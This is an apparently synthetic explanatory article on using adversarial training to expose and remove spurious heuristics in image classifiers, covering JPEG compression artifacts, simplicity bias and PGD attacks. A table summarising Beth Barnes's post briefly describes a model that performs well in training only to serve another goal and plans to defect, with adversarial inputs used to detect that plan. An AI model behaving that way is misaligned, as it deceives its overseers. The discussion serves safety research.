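# Using adversarial training to find and remove spurious heuristics learned from dataset correlations

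## The dog classifier and the idea of adversarial training

Adversarial training is a machine learning method in which a search procedure, the adversary, alters inputs so that a model errs on them, and the model then trains on the altered inputs with their correct labels. Much of the research on it concerns security. A change to an image that no person would notice can make an otherwise accurate neural network give a wrong answer, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) names autonomous cars, face recognition and malware detection as areas where this matters. The paper also takes such errors as a sign that networks fail to learn the underlying concepts robustly. This suggests a second use for adversarial training, even where there is no attacker. It can help find out whether a model has learned the intended concept or only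 something that happened to accompany it in the training data, and correct the model if necessary.

*Some thoughts on why adversarial training might be useful*, a short post by Beth Barnes, lists finding and removing spurious heuristics as the first of four uses for adversarial training. Barnes published it on 8 December 2021 on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Her example is a model that classifies images successfully by attending to high-frequency noise. A reader adapted this example to dog photographs in a comment under the post.

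Suppose researchers want a classifier, a program that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels, here "dog" or "no dog". They collect photographs, label them, and preprocess the files, such as by resizing or compressing them. Most of the dog photographs go through a step that the others do not, and this step leaves a faint high-frequency artifact. Frequency in an image is how quickly brightness or colour changes from pixel to pixel. A sky that darkens gradually towards the horizon is low-frequency, while a pattern that flips between slightly lighter and slightly darker every pixel or two is high-frequency. People rarely notice such a pattern when it is faint, but a classifier receives the pixel values as numbers, which contain both the pattern and the dog.

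A feature is any property of the input that a model can use to choose a label. The shape of the dog is a core feature because it belongs to the concept the researchers have in mind. The artifact is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with dogs. A heuristic is the rule a model learns for choosing a label, and "answer *dog* when the artifact is present" is a spurious heuristic.

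The dog classifier is a thought experiment. The comment describes no actual dataset or trained model and gives no measurements. Compression artifacts do exist in large training datasets, though, and *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) is about them.

### From ambiguous data to a learned artifact

The first of the comment's four steps is that "contains a dog" and "contains the artifact" give the same answer on nearly every photograph in the collection. They disagree only on exceptions, such as the few dog photographs that skipped the preprocessing step. Standard training, which has no adversary, minimises average error on the collection, and a few exceptions barely change that average. Researchers normally test the model on photographs held back from training, but if those photographs went through the same preprocessing, a classifier that looks only for the artifact passes the test too.

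Machine-learning researchers call this situation underspecification, meaning that several rules fit the data and nothing in the training procedure specifies which one the researchers wanted. D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues (2020) call a pipeline (the data, model design and training procedure together) underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. These predictors may behave very differently outside that domain.

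Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021) shows the effect in real image models. The researchers trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on the same data with the same procedure. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices made in training. They performed almost equally well on the standard validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but their scores spread apart on some tests with corrupted versions of those images, such as pixelated or blurred ones. Models with equal validation scores can therefore have learned different rules, so a good score does not establish what a model has learned. The experiment does not identify the features on which the fifty models differed, and a gap on blurred images is far from proof of a spurious heuristic.

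The commenter describes preprocessing as a parameter that the researchers meant to leave open, because how an image was saved doesn't affect whether it shows a dog, but that the training data fixed by accident. The commenter sees the same fault in agents that train in one simulated environment and must then act in a world whose parameters nobody knows exactly. Such an agent can learn a policy that works only for the values it trained with. Adversarial domain randomisation is meant to prevent this by having an adversary vary those values during training. The cases differ in that the agent does best to infer the parameter and act on it, whereas the dog classifier does best to ignore it.

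In the second step, standard training produces a model that depends on the artifact. This happens because networks learn some features more easily than others. Underspecification alone does not imply it, since data that fit two rules equally well could just as easily yield the right one. *Invisible Shortcuts* reports from earlier research that networks rely more strongly on a simple spurious feature than on a more informative one when the informative one is harder to learn. Here the dog's shape is harder to learn because it varies with breed, pose, distance and lighting, while a regular pixel pattern hardly varies. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) found that ImageNet-trained models learn broadly similar patterns called "frequency shortcuts", small sets of frequencies that are easy to learn and sufficient for a high classification rate.

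A model that does this has made no mistake by the standard of average error. Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, remarks that a high-frequency pattern humans do not notice is "fair game" for telling image classes apart, since no rule gives priority to the features people find salient. The fault is that the researchers asked for something different from what they wanted.

### Breaking the artifact and leaving the dog

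The third step introduces the adversary, which can be explained geometrically. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. A classifier divides that space into regions, one for each label. The decision boundary is where the label changes, and the margin is the distance from a given photograph to that boundary. For a classifier that relies on the artifact, the margin is short in an odd direction. Erasing the pattern changes each number only slightly but moves the photograph across the boundary from "dog" to "no dog".

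The adversary searches for crossings of this kind. Its changes to a photograph must be limited, because otherwise it could replace the dog with a teapot, and "no dog" would be the right answer. The researchers therefore define a perturbation set, which contains the alterations the adversary is allowed to make. The commenter suggests a norm ball, a common choice that contains every alteration up to a certain size under some measure of size. The largest size allowed is called the budget, written ε. Under the measure that Mądry and colleagues use, the budget is the most that any single pixel value may change.

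An adversarial example is an input altered within these limits so that the model gives the wrong output even though the correct label has not changed. The adversary can weaken the artifact in a photograph of a spaniel so that the model outputs "no dog", or add the artifact to a photograph of a kitchen so that the model outputs "dog". The artifact is a non-robust feature because it predicts the label on ordinary data, but an alteration in the perturbation set can make it misleading.

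The search is useful in practice because it works even when nobody has guessed that there is an artifact. Researchers who already knew about the artifact could simply preprocess all their photographs the same way. During training, a program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters and adjusts them to reduce the loss, which is a number that measures how bad the model's answer is. As Davis explains, the same calculation with respect to the pixels shows how to adjust the image to increase the loss. If the model relies on the artifact, the gradient will tend to point towards changes that disturb it.

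A program can find inputs with a high loss, but, as Davis points out, it cannot confirm that they are adversarial examples. A person has to judge whether the picture still shows a dog. In practice, researchers replace that judgement with a small limit on how much each pixel can change, and assume that the label still holds within it.

In the fourth step, the model trains on the altered photographs with their correct labels. The spaniel without its artifact is still labeled a dog, and the kitchen with an artifact is still labeled a kitchen. The artifact no longer predicts the label on these images, so a model that still relies on it makes errors, which training reduces. The dog's shape predicts the label as well as before. The adversary usually makes new examples as the model changes, because alterations that fooled an earlier version may not fool the current one.

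According to the comment, the model "can now learn" that the pattern does not matter, and can use more of its capacity for dog features. The first claim follows from the set-up, as long as the budget is large enough to reach the artifact. The second is less certain, because Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images. The boundary has to stay clear of a whole region around each image, so it takes a more complicated shape. A small network may have no capacity to spare, even if it ignores the artifact.

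### The standard loss and the adversarial loss

Both kinds of training come down to minimising an average. Standard training looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

Here x is an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and y is its correct label. θ is the model's parameters, all the numbers that training adjusts. L is the loss; a common choice is cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. 𝒟 is the distribution the examples come from, and 𝔼 is the average over it, which in practice is an average over the training set. The formula means finding the parameters with the smallest average loss.

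Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, changes what goes into the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The new symbol δ is an alteration, a list of numbers to add to the pixel values, and 𝒮 is the perturbation set. If each pixel value can change by at most ε, 𝒮 contains every δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε. For each photograph, the adversary picks the δ that makes the loss largest, and the formula averages the loss over these worst cases. Keeping the label y fixed inside the maximum expresses the assumption that the alteration leaves the dog intact.

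Two idealised classifiers, one relying on the artifact and the other on the dog's shape, show the effect of the change. Their standard losses are almost equal, so the first formula gives hardly any reason to prefer one to the other. Under the second formula, the artifact classifier has a much higher loss, because the adversary can fool it on nearly every photograph by altering the artifact, while none of the small changes allowed can turn a spaniel's shape into something else. A real network will usually mix the two features, and the second formula then pushes it to rely less on the artifact.

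Solving the problem means alternating between its two halves. For the inner one, the maximum, the simplest method takes a single step from the photograph, moving each pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

where ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the pixels and sgn keeps only the sign of each entry. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each. Whenever a step leaves the perturbation set, the procedure moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. For the outer half, the program puts the altered photographs in place of the originals and updates θ in the ordinary way.

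Such a search is not generally guaranteed to find the true maximum. To test how well it works, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images from two standard datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. The searches ended at many different alterations but reached similar losses, with no outliers. This is good evidence that methods of this type seldom miss an alteration with a much higher loss, though the researchers accept that isolated ones could exist.

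If a model reached a small adversarial loss, no alteration in 𝒮 would fool it. This is a strong property, but it covers only the alterations in 𝒮. Suppose most of the dogs in the photographs also stand on grass. The grass is as spurious as the artifact, but changing each pixel by a few brightness levels can't remove it, so a model trained against this adversary could still use the grass to identify dogs.

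### Other reasons for adversarial training

The other three reasons on Barnes's list concern models with different faults, and the fault determines what kind of example is worth finding.

| What is wrong with the model | What the adversary looks for | Does the failure need to be serious? | Is it a "surprise" to the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has learned a heuristic that works through an arbitrary correlation in the data | Inputs on which the heuristic and the intended answer come apart | No | Yes |
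| It performs well in training because that serves some other goal, and it plans to defect | Situations that look like a real opportunity to defect | No, detecting the plan is enough | No |
| It is generally aligned, but an adversary or a very unlikely input can turn it, briefly or permanently | Inputs that have this effect | Yes | In effect, since it cannot tell in advance which inputs will do it |
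| It is aligned but sometimes incompetent, and may for instance fail to recognise an oncoming car | Situations in which it fails | Yes | Yes |

A trivial error can reveal a spurious heuristic. An image of a spaniel that the classifier misses is useful even if the mistake itself doesn't matter to anyone, because the image distinguishes between two rules that agree everywhere else. With the incompetent driver, the aim is to prevent harm, so an adversary that found a thousand scratched bumpers but no collisions would not have helped.

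Barnes puts "surprise" in quotation marks, and the word need not imply feelings. A classifier that relies on the artifact applies the same rule to photographs without it and gives a wrong answer, so an adversarial example only has to break the correlation. A model that plans to defect, by contrast, has in some sense already prepared for the situation in which it fails, so the adversary has to imitate that situation convincingly.

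The post also describes a borderline case that resembles the dog classifier, in which a model that is supposed to recognise injuries does not count a gunshot wound as one. The model may lack an adequate concept of injury, which Barnes regards as a failure of capability. It may understand what people want but pursue something else, which is a failure of alignment. Or it may have the concept but have settled on injuries from swords and knives, because almost all the injuries in its training data involved those. Barnes is unsure how to classify this last possibility and proposes asking whether the problem would shrink as models become more capable. Barnes tentatively answers yes, because a more capable model will be better at guessing what humans want and at asking when it is uncertain. That is plausible for a system that can ask, but an image classifier trained only on labelled photographs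 cannot. If the labels fit the dog and the artifact equally well, extra capability gives the classifier no further information about which of them the researchers meant.

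## Image artifacts that correlate with labels in real datasets

Researchers who build detectors of AI-generated images have run into the dog classifier's problem in practice. They train a classifier to tell photographs from generated images, but the two usually come in different file formats. Photographs from the web are mostly JPEG files. JPEG saves space by splitting an image into small blocks, describing each block as a mixture of patterns of different frequencies, and rounding the strength of each pattern, usually most coarsely at high frequencies. This rounding leaves faint traces in the pixel values that remain after a program opens the file. Generated images are mostly PNG files, which preserve pixel values exactly.

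Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, found that JPEG compression differed between natural and generated images in all six datasets they surveyed. A detector trained on such data can score well by answering "natural" whenever it detects JPEG traces. To find out whether detectors do this, they trained ResNet-50 networks on GenImage, which pairs ImageNet photographs with the output of eight image generators, and then compressed the generated test images. The detectors labelled more of these images natural after compression. Because compression may also remove genuine traces of the generator, the researchers ran a second test on FFHQ, a collection of uncompressed face photographs, which contain no such traces. A detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney classified 80.45% of the uncompressed photographs as natural. After mild compression, at quality 95 out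 of 100, it classified 94.84% as natural, and at quality 60 it classified all of them as natural. The faces were the same throughout, so the detector was responding to the compression.

The researchers then compressed the generated training images to quality 96, kept only photographs of that quality, and matched the image sizes. Detectors trained on this set averaged 82.74% across the generators, up from 71.68%, with about 75,000 training images instead of 320,000. The comparison may slightly overstate the improvement, because the researchers also compressed the PNG test images to quality 96.

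### JPEG settings and class labels in ImageNet

In those datasets, the artifact predicts the label of nearly every image. A general collection such as ImageNet consists mostly of JPEG files, so any correlation must come from finer differences, such as compression strength.

Image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called its representation, can retain traces of how the image was processed and what type of camera took it. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a linear classifier to predict an image's processing from its representation. With some of the encoders that learn by matching images to captions, the classifier identified which of six JPEG settings had been used more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The researchers also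 collected 730 pairs of photographs, each pair showing one scene taken with a smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, encoders often failed to pick out its pair when the other candidates came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. The researchers could not establish why encoders retain these traces.

*Invisible Shortcuts*, by largely the same team, proposes that the settings correlate with the class labels, so that a network gains by representing them. To measure the correlation, the researchers treated each combination of JPEG quality and colour storage as one setting and computed Cramér's V, a standard measure of association between two sets of categories:

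$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,\min(r-1,\;c-1)}},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{i,j}\frac{(O_{ij}-E_{ij})^2}{E_{ij}}.$$

Here O is the number of images of class i with setting j, and E is the number expected if class and setting were independent. There are n images, r classes and c settings. V is 0 when every class has the same mix of settings and 1 when the association is as strong as possible, for example when the class determines the setting.

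V was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, the usual version with 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,800. Both values are low, and chance could explain a good part of each, though not all. Even if classes and settings were independent, a finite dataset with more classes than settings would give a V of roughly √((r−1)/n), where r is the number of classes and n the number of images. That is about 0.03 for the 1.28 million images of ImageNet-1k and 0.04 for the 14 million of ImageNet-21k. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k represented the settings more clearly than networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k, but they also differed in the amount of data and somewhat in training recipe, so this comparison is only weak evidence that the higher V was the cause.

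A controlled experiment gives much better evidence. The researchers defined 22 JPEG settings, combining eleven quality levels from 75 to 95 with two ways of storing colour, and randomly assigned one to each ImageNet-1k class. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise, which makes V roughly equal to p. Even at p = 100%, about 45 classes share each setting, so an image's setting rules out about 950 classes but cannot identify the class by itself. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the dataset.

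As the correlation rose, a linear classifier could read the JPEG setting more accurately from the network's representation. At p = 0, its accuracy was close to chance and lower than for a network trained on the original ImageNet, which supports the view that the original correlations matter. As the correlation rose, the network also represented resizing, camera make and lens aperture more clearly, although nobody had tied these to the classes. It seems to have become more sensitive to fine pixel patterns in general.

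The other was interference with class prediction. The researchers measured it with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a test image the most common class among the training images with the most similar representations. In the first test, training images of the correct class had the same JPEG setting as the test image, and all other training images had a different one. In the second test, the researchers reversed this arrangement. If compression did not affect an encoder's representations, accuracy would be the same in both tests, so the gap in accuracy measures the interference.

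Accuracy on the original test images did not fall noticeably when the correlation was weak, but it fell a lot when the correlation was strong. When the researchers processed the test images with the same class-specific settings as the training images, accuracy rose with p, because the network relied increasingly on compression and compression still predicted the class. Test photographs held out at random from the training collection have the same correlation between compression and class.

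A common robustness test, in which all the training images have one setting and all the test images another, can also miss the problem. Ramos and colleagues found that this mismatch usually left accuracy only slightly below the baseline, while accuracy changed greatly when the setting depended on the class. This is because a uniform change moves a test image away from the training images of every class alike, so it favours no class.

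Correlations of this kind also come from how people take photographs. In LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, *Invisible Shortcuts* found that pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The researchers drew three subsets of 6.4 million images, with V between topic and camera settings of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396, and trained a network on each. Interference from the camera settings increased with the correlation, and class accuracy was highest on the subset with the weakest correlation. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, separates spurious correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling introduces. Careful collection can remove a correlation between dogs and a particular JPEG setting, because the two have no natural connection, but even a larger or more representative sample will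 link football with long focal lengths, because photographers use long lenses at matches.

### Two ways to reduce the dependence

*Invisible Shortcuts* also tested two remedies on a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. One was augmentation, or altering the training images at random. The researchers added colour changes, conversion to grey and blurring to the usual alterations. Blurring weakens the fine patterns that compression leaves, so a network often trained on blurred images benefits less from using those patterns.

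The other remedy works on a trained network. It adds a linear layer that transforms the network's representation and a classifier that predicts the JPEG setting from the layer's output. Training alternates between the two, starting with the classifier, which learns to predict the setting as accurately as possible. The layer then learns to make those predictions as uninformative as possible and to push apart images that share a setting, while keeping its output close to the original representation. The researchers repeated this cycle ten times.

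They call this method adversarial, but it differs from adversarial training as defined here. The opponent predicts JPEG settings and never alters an image to make the network err, so the method produces no adversarial examples. It also doesn't use the correct class labels. Unlike a search for adversarial examples, it requires somebody to name the suspected attribute beforehand.

| Remedy | JPEG setting predicted | Resizing predicted | Class accuracy | Interference from JPEG | Interference from resizing |
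|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 63.4% | 78.2% | 2.7 points | 4.2 points |
| Augmentation | 30.7% | 53.1% | 77.3% | 1.4 points | 1.8 points |
| Linear layer | 31.2% | 56.1% | 77.2% | 0.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Both | 24.7% | 46.9% | 76.5% | 0.3 points | 0.7 points |

Random guessing would identify the JPEG setting 17% of the time and the resizing 33% of the time, so even the combination leaves traces, though they now barely affect class prediction. The linear layer was trained only on JPEG settings, but it also reduced sensitivity to resizing and cameras. This is encouraging because earlier work found that suppressing one spurious feature can strengthen others.

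Augmentation raised accuracy from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. It is unclear how much of this comes from ignoring compression, because sketches have little colour and training on grey images may help with them directly.

Whether a trace is spurious depends on the task. The researchers report that networks trained with strong JPEG correlations are better at detecting generated images, and they consider sensitivity to fine pixel patterns useful for that task. But they followed the set-up of an earlier detection study, and Grommelt and colleagues list that study's dataset among those in which the photographs are JPEGs and the fakes are PNGs. Some of the advantage could therefore come from recognising JPEG files.

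### Why a network takes the artifact when the concept is available

The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple models. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. The simplest features separate the classes with a single straight cut. A feature is less simple if the classes alternate in bands along it, because the boundary then needs several cuts.

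One dataset joins two pictures into one image, with a handwritten zero or one in the upper half and a car or a truck in the lower half. Zeros always come with cars and ones with trucks, so either half is enough to find the label. After training, the researchers shuffled the digits among the test images, and the networks did no better than guessing. Shuffling the vehicles instead left performance unchanged, so the networks had learned nothing useful about cars and trucks. On other synthetic data, networks still preferred the simple feature even when it was less reliable than the complex ones. Adversarial training did not remove the bias on these datasets, which is a reason for caution about the method as a whole. The datasets are artificial, though, and the ImageNet experiment with JPEG settings shows a milder effect, in which networks lost accuracy gradually as the correlation grew.

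LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a result of this kind for a small network. Each input is a list of d numbers, all of them 1 or −1, and the correct label is

$$y=-x_1x_2.$$

The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two numbers, so it is 1 when they differ and −1 when they agree. Neither number predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples and its opposite in the rest.

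In a two-layer network under ordinary gradient training, the weights on the third number grow first, and exponentially fast. The network soon classifies most examples correctly and confidently. The loss and gradient from these examples are then small, so they do little to make the network learn the combination of the first two numbers. As d increases, accuracy tends to 100% on the examples where the third number agrees with the label and to 0% on the others. This happens with about the amount of data that would be enough to learn XOR if the third number were uninformative.

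The theorem assumes that λ shrinks towards zero as d grows, so it covers cases where exceptions almost disappear, like the few dog photographs that were not preprocessed. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that, when the share of exceptions is fixed, the network eventually learns XOR and retains the spurious feature. Ordinary ImageNet has weak correlations, so it is presumably closer to this second case.

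Networks can learn a spurious feature even when it is rare. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class. In datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images, one to three marked examples were enough for networks to start associating the pattern with that class. Patterns of random noise spread over the whole image generally had a stronger effect than small local marks. Accuracy on unmarked test images barely changed. V is also small in such cases, at about 0.02 for three marked images of one class among 60,000 images in ten equal classes.

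A feature can also correlate with labels without being visible to people. Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split small photographs into low-frequency and high-frequency parts. They show eight images for which a network correctly classified the high-frequency part, in which a person can make out almost nothing, but misclassified the low-frequency part, which looks just like the original. They stress that this is different from overfitting, in which a network memorises peculiarities of single training images. A high-frequency pattern can hold across both the training and test sets. The eight images prove that such cases exist but don't show that they are typical. Networks trained on low frequencies alone reached up to 77% accuracy on ordinary test images, while those trained on high frequencies alone reached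 at most 20%.

However, networks have no fixed preference for one end of the frequency spectrum. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues made four synthetic datasets, each with one class that had frequencies from only a single band. Networks learned that class first whether its band was the lowest or the highest, because the order of learning depended on how clearly the band set the class apart. To find frequency shortcuts in real photographs, the researchers ranked frequencies by how much the loss rose without them and kept only the top 5%. Using the frequencies most important for zebras, a network still recognised 80% of the zebras, but it also labelled 12% of the other animals and vehicles as zebras when their images were filtered the same way. It classified a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra with 99.84% confidence.

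*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* found that a network recognised the class "window screen" in 66% of full images and in 94% of images reduced to about 5% of their frequencies. Classes with such frequency shortcuts did better than others on corrupted photographs, which keep most of their texture, and worse on paintings and cartoons, which do not. They were also more robust to small adversarial changes to the pixels, probably because such changes hardly affect texture. An adversary with a small perturbation budget may therefore be unable to disrupt cues such as the zebra's stripes or the grass behind the dogs.

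### Auditing a dataset before training

Checking the files and their history can catch many artifacts before anyone trains a model or runs an adversary. This takes little effort, and it should be done on the original files because preprocessing discards the metadata but leaves the artifacts in the pixels.

1. List the properties of every file: format, dimensions, JPEG quality, colour storage, camera and exposure data, source, and each processing step it went through. Include the quantisation table, the list of rounding steps stored in a JPEG file. In one dataset examined in *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), all the photographs shared one such table and all the generated images another, so a program could separate the classes without reading a pixel.

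2. Tabulate each property against the label and compute V. Then shuffle the labels and compute it again to see how large a value chance produces. Look at individual cells of the table as well, since a setting that occurs in a handful of images, all of one class, hardly affects the total.

3. Train a small classifier on the metadata alone, with no pixels. If it predicts the labels of held-back files better than chance, an image model may be able to do the same through the traces.

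4. Compare the average frequency spectrum of each class with those of the others, which can reveal processing that left no metadata. For each frequency, the measure that Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues devised counts the classes with less energy than the class in question and subtracts the number with more. Extreme values over a wide range of frequencies deserve a look, although they may reflect a core feature.

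5. If a trained model already exists, save the same test images at several settings and follow its raw scores for each class. *BIAS-ID* (2026), a framework for testing detectors in this way, warns that a drop in accuracy is not enough to diagnose a bias. If compression pushes every score towards "natural", the detector gains on photographs what it loses on generated images, and the average may hide both changes. A format difference can even reverse the apparent effect. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), compression seemed to improve detection until the researchers corrected for photographs having started as JPEG files and fakes as PNG files.

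6. Remove the differences where possible. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) describes passing all images through one save procedure with identical quantisation tables. This equalises the last step but not the earlier ones. A photograph that was already a JPEG file has now gone through compression twice and a PNG image only once, and the pixels can show the difference. Repeat the spectrum comparison on the new files, and keep the original metadata so that later tests can group images by their history.

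## Choosing what the adversary may change

An audit removes only the differences that somebody thought to list. An adversary can find others, as long as its perturbation set includes changes that break the cue and no changes that alter the correct label.

If the allowed changes cannot disrupt the cue, as with the grass and a small pixel budget, the heuristic survives training, and researchers may mistake the model's resistance to attack for evidence that it has learned the concept. If the allowed changes can alter the correct label, the adversary will turn a dog into something else, because doing so reliably raises the loss. The training program still labels the result "dog", so the model learns to ignore the features that identify a dog.

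Where a single number measures the size of an alteration, the two conditions become limits on the budget for an image x:

$$r(x)\ \le\ \varepsilon\ <\ \varepsilon^*(x).$$

Here r(x) is the size of the smallest alteration that removes the cue, and ε*(x) is the size of the smallest one that changes the true class. If the cue is a faint artifact, r is small and many budgets work. If the cue is the lawn behind a dog, r may be larger than ε*, because repainting a wide lawn can take more change than painting over a small dog. No budget works in that case, so the researchers need a different kind of alteration.

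### Small changes to the pixels

Most researchers limit the adversary with a norm, a measure of the size of a list of numbers. The two usual ones are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2},$$

where δᵢ is the change to the i-th pixel value. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still defines adversarial examples by a norm ball, so this remains a common choice.

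The ℓ∞ norm limits the largest single change, so the adversary can change every pixel value by that much. The ℓ2 norm limits the combined size of the changes, so the adversary can concentrate them in a few places. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows each value to move by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used that budget and an ℓ2 budget of 2.5 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. With the ℓ2 budget, an adversary could shift all 3,072 values in a photograph by about eleven brightness steps, or turn two black pixels white and leave the rest alone.

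Suppose the dog artifact shifts pixel values by two or three steps. An ℓ∞ adversary that can change each value by up to eight steps can cancel the artifact, mask it with another pattern or add it to a photograph of a kitchen. But it can't replace a lawn with a beach. A patch of lawn might have red, green and blue values of 70, 120 and 40, and a patch of dry sand 210, 190 and 150. Turning the lawn into sand would take changes of 140, 70 and 110 steps, so the adversary can only make the lawn slightly yellower.

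The adversary may still disrupt the network's response to the lawn in a dog photograph without visibly changing the lawn. Training on such examples does not teach the network to stop using lawns to identify dogs, because every altered dog photograph keeps its lawn and its label. The network may instead learn to recognise lawns more consistently, and adversarial training can increase a model's reliance on backgrounds.

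A budget of 8/255 is small but visible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured its effect with LPIPS, which uses a neural network's internal representations to score how different two images look. The average score was 0.067, compared with 0.006 for resaving the image as a nearly lossless JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) ran a survey that asked 330 people to spot altered images. The survey first showed them an image altered by 8/255 as an example of a highly perturbed one.

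### Projected gradient descent

The standard search within a norm ball is projected gradient descent (PGD). With common settings for CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

```
given: image x with pixel values from 0 to 1, correct label y,
       model parameters θ
ε = 8/255        largest change to any pixel value
α = 2/255        size of one step

δ = random numbers between −ε and ε, one for each pixel value
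δ = clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x          keep a valid image
repeat 10 times:
    g = gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
    δ = δ + α · sign(g)            raise the loss
    δ = clip(δ, −ε, ε)             return to the budget
    δ = clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x      keep a valid image
return x + δ
```

The function "clip" replaces any number outside the stated limits with the nearest limit. The random start gives the model a different example each time the same photograph appears, so Mądry and colleagues saw no need for several starts in one round of training. Ten steps of 2/255 can cover 20/255, enough to cross the whole permitted range of 16/255. Mądry and colleagues originally trained with seven steps of this size.

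For an ℓ2 budget, the program scales the gradient to length α instead of taking its sign, and shrinks δ to length ε whenever it is longer. Nakkiran used ten steps of length 0.5.

A single large step needs less computation, but it can fail as a training method. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks this way with a large perturbation budget, the networks overfitted to the narrow range of examples that one step produces. They did poorly on unaltered images and had no resistance to PGD.

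Ten steps require a lot of computation, however. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured this computation in forward passes, or single runs of the network on an input. An ordinary training iteration is equivalent to about three forward passes, and their adversarial iteration to about 27. The ten search steps account for 20 of these, and most of the rest comes from a loss that compares the network's outputs on the altered and unaltered image.

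The pseudocode describes an untargeted attack, which looks for any wrong answer. A targeted attack looks for a particular one. The program puts the target label t in place of y and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that the loss for t falls:

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta-\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_\delta L(\theta,x+\delta,t)\big).$$

When the only classes are "dog" and "no dog", targeted and untargeted attacks have the same aim. With many classes, a targeted attack can suggest what the model associates with each one. Nakkiran gives the example of altering a picture of a dog until the model classifies it as a plane. Planes usually appear against blue sky, so the gradient may well make the picture bluer. Untargeted attacks suit training because the adversarial loss is a maximum over all permitted errors. Targeted attacks are more useful for examining one suspected confusion.

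### Alterations that a pixel budget leaves out

Machine learning researchers Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued in 2019 that their field had concentrated too much on small perturbations, which they see as one narrow kind of distribution shift (a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on). Models fail under many such shifts because they rely on superficial correlations, and adversarial examples are the worst case of this problem. A model that resists small perturbations may just rely on other superficial correlations. They noted that adversarial training made models more robust to medium- and high-frequency changes but less robust to low-frequency ones. It reduced accuracy on images with simulated fog, a low-frequency change, from 85.7% to 55.3%.

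A paper by Andrew Ilyas and others attributed adversarial examples partly to non-robust features. Replying to a comment on that paper in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) fully agreed that norm-bounded changes are a very small part of what models should withstand. They explained that their purpose was to show that models rely on patterns people cannot perceive, and that other families of such patterns would only strengthen that conclusion.

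Both positions are sound because they address different questions. A narrow perturbation set can establish that a model uses a certain fragile feature, but researchers who suspect that a model relies on lawns in images need an adversary that can change the lawns.

| Alteration | What it can expose in the dog classifier | What it requires | How the label can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | The artifact and other faint patterns, even unsuspected ones | Gradients, about ten steps per image | A large budget can alter the dog |
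| Changes within a frequency band | Reliance on fine patterns as opposed to coarse ones, or the reverse | Gradients and a choice of band | Fine detail may be what separates two breeds |
| Recompression and resizing | Reliance on how somebody processed the file | A list of settings, no gradients | Heavy compression can wipe out a small dog |
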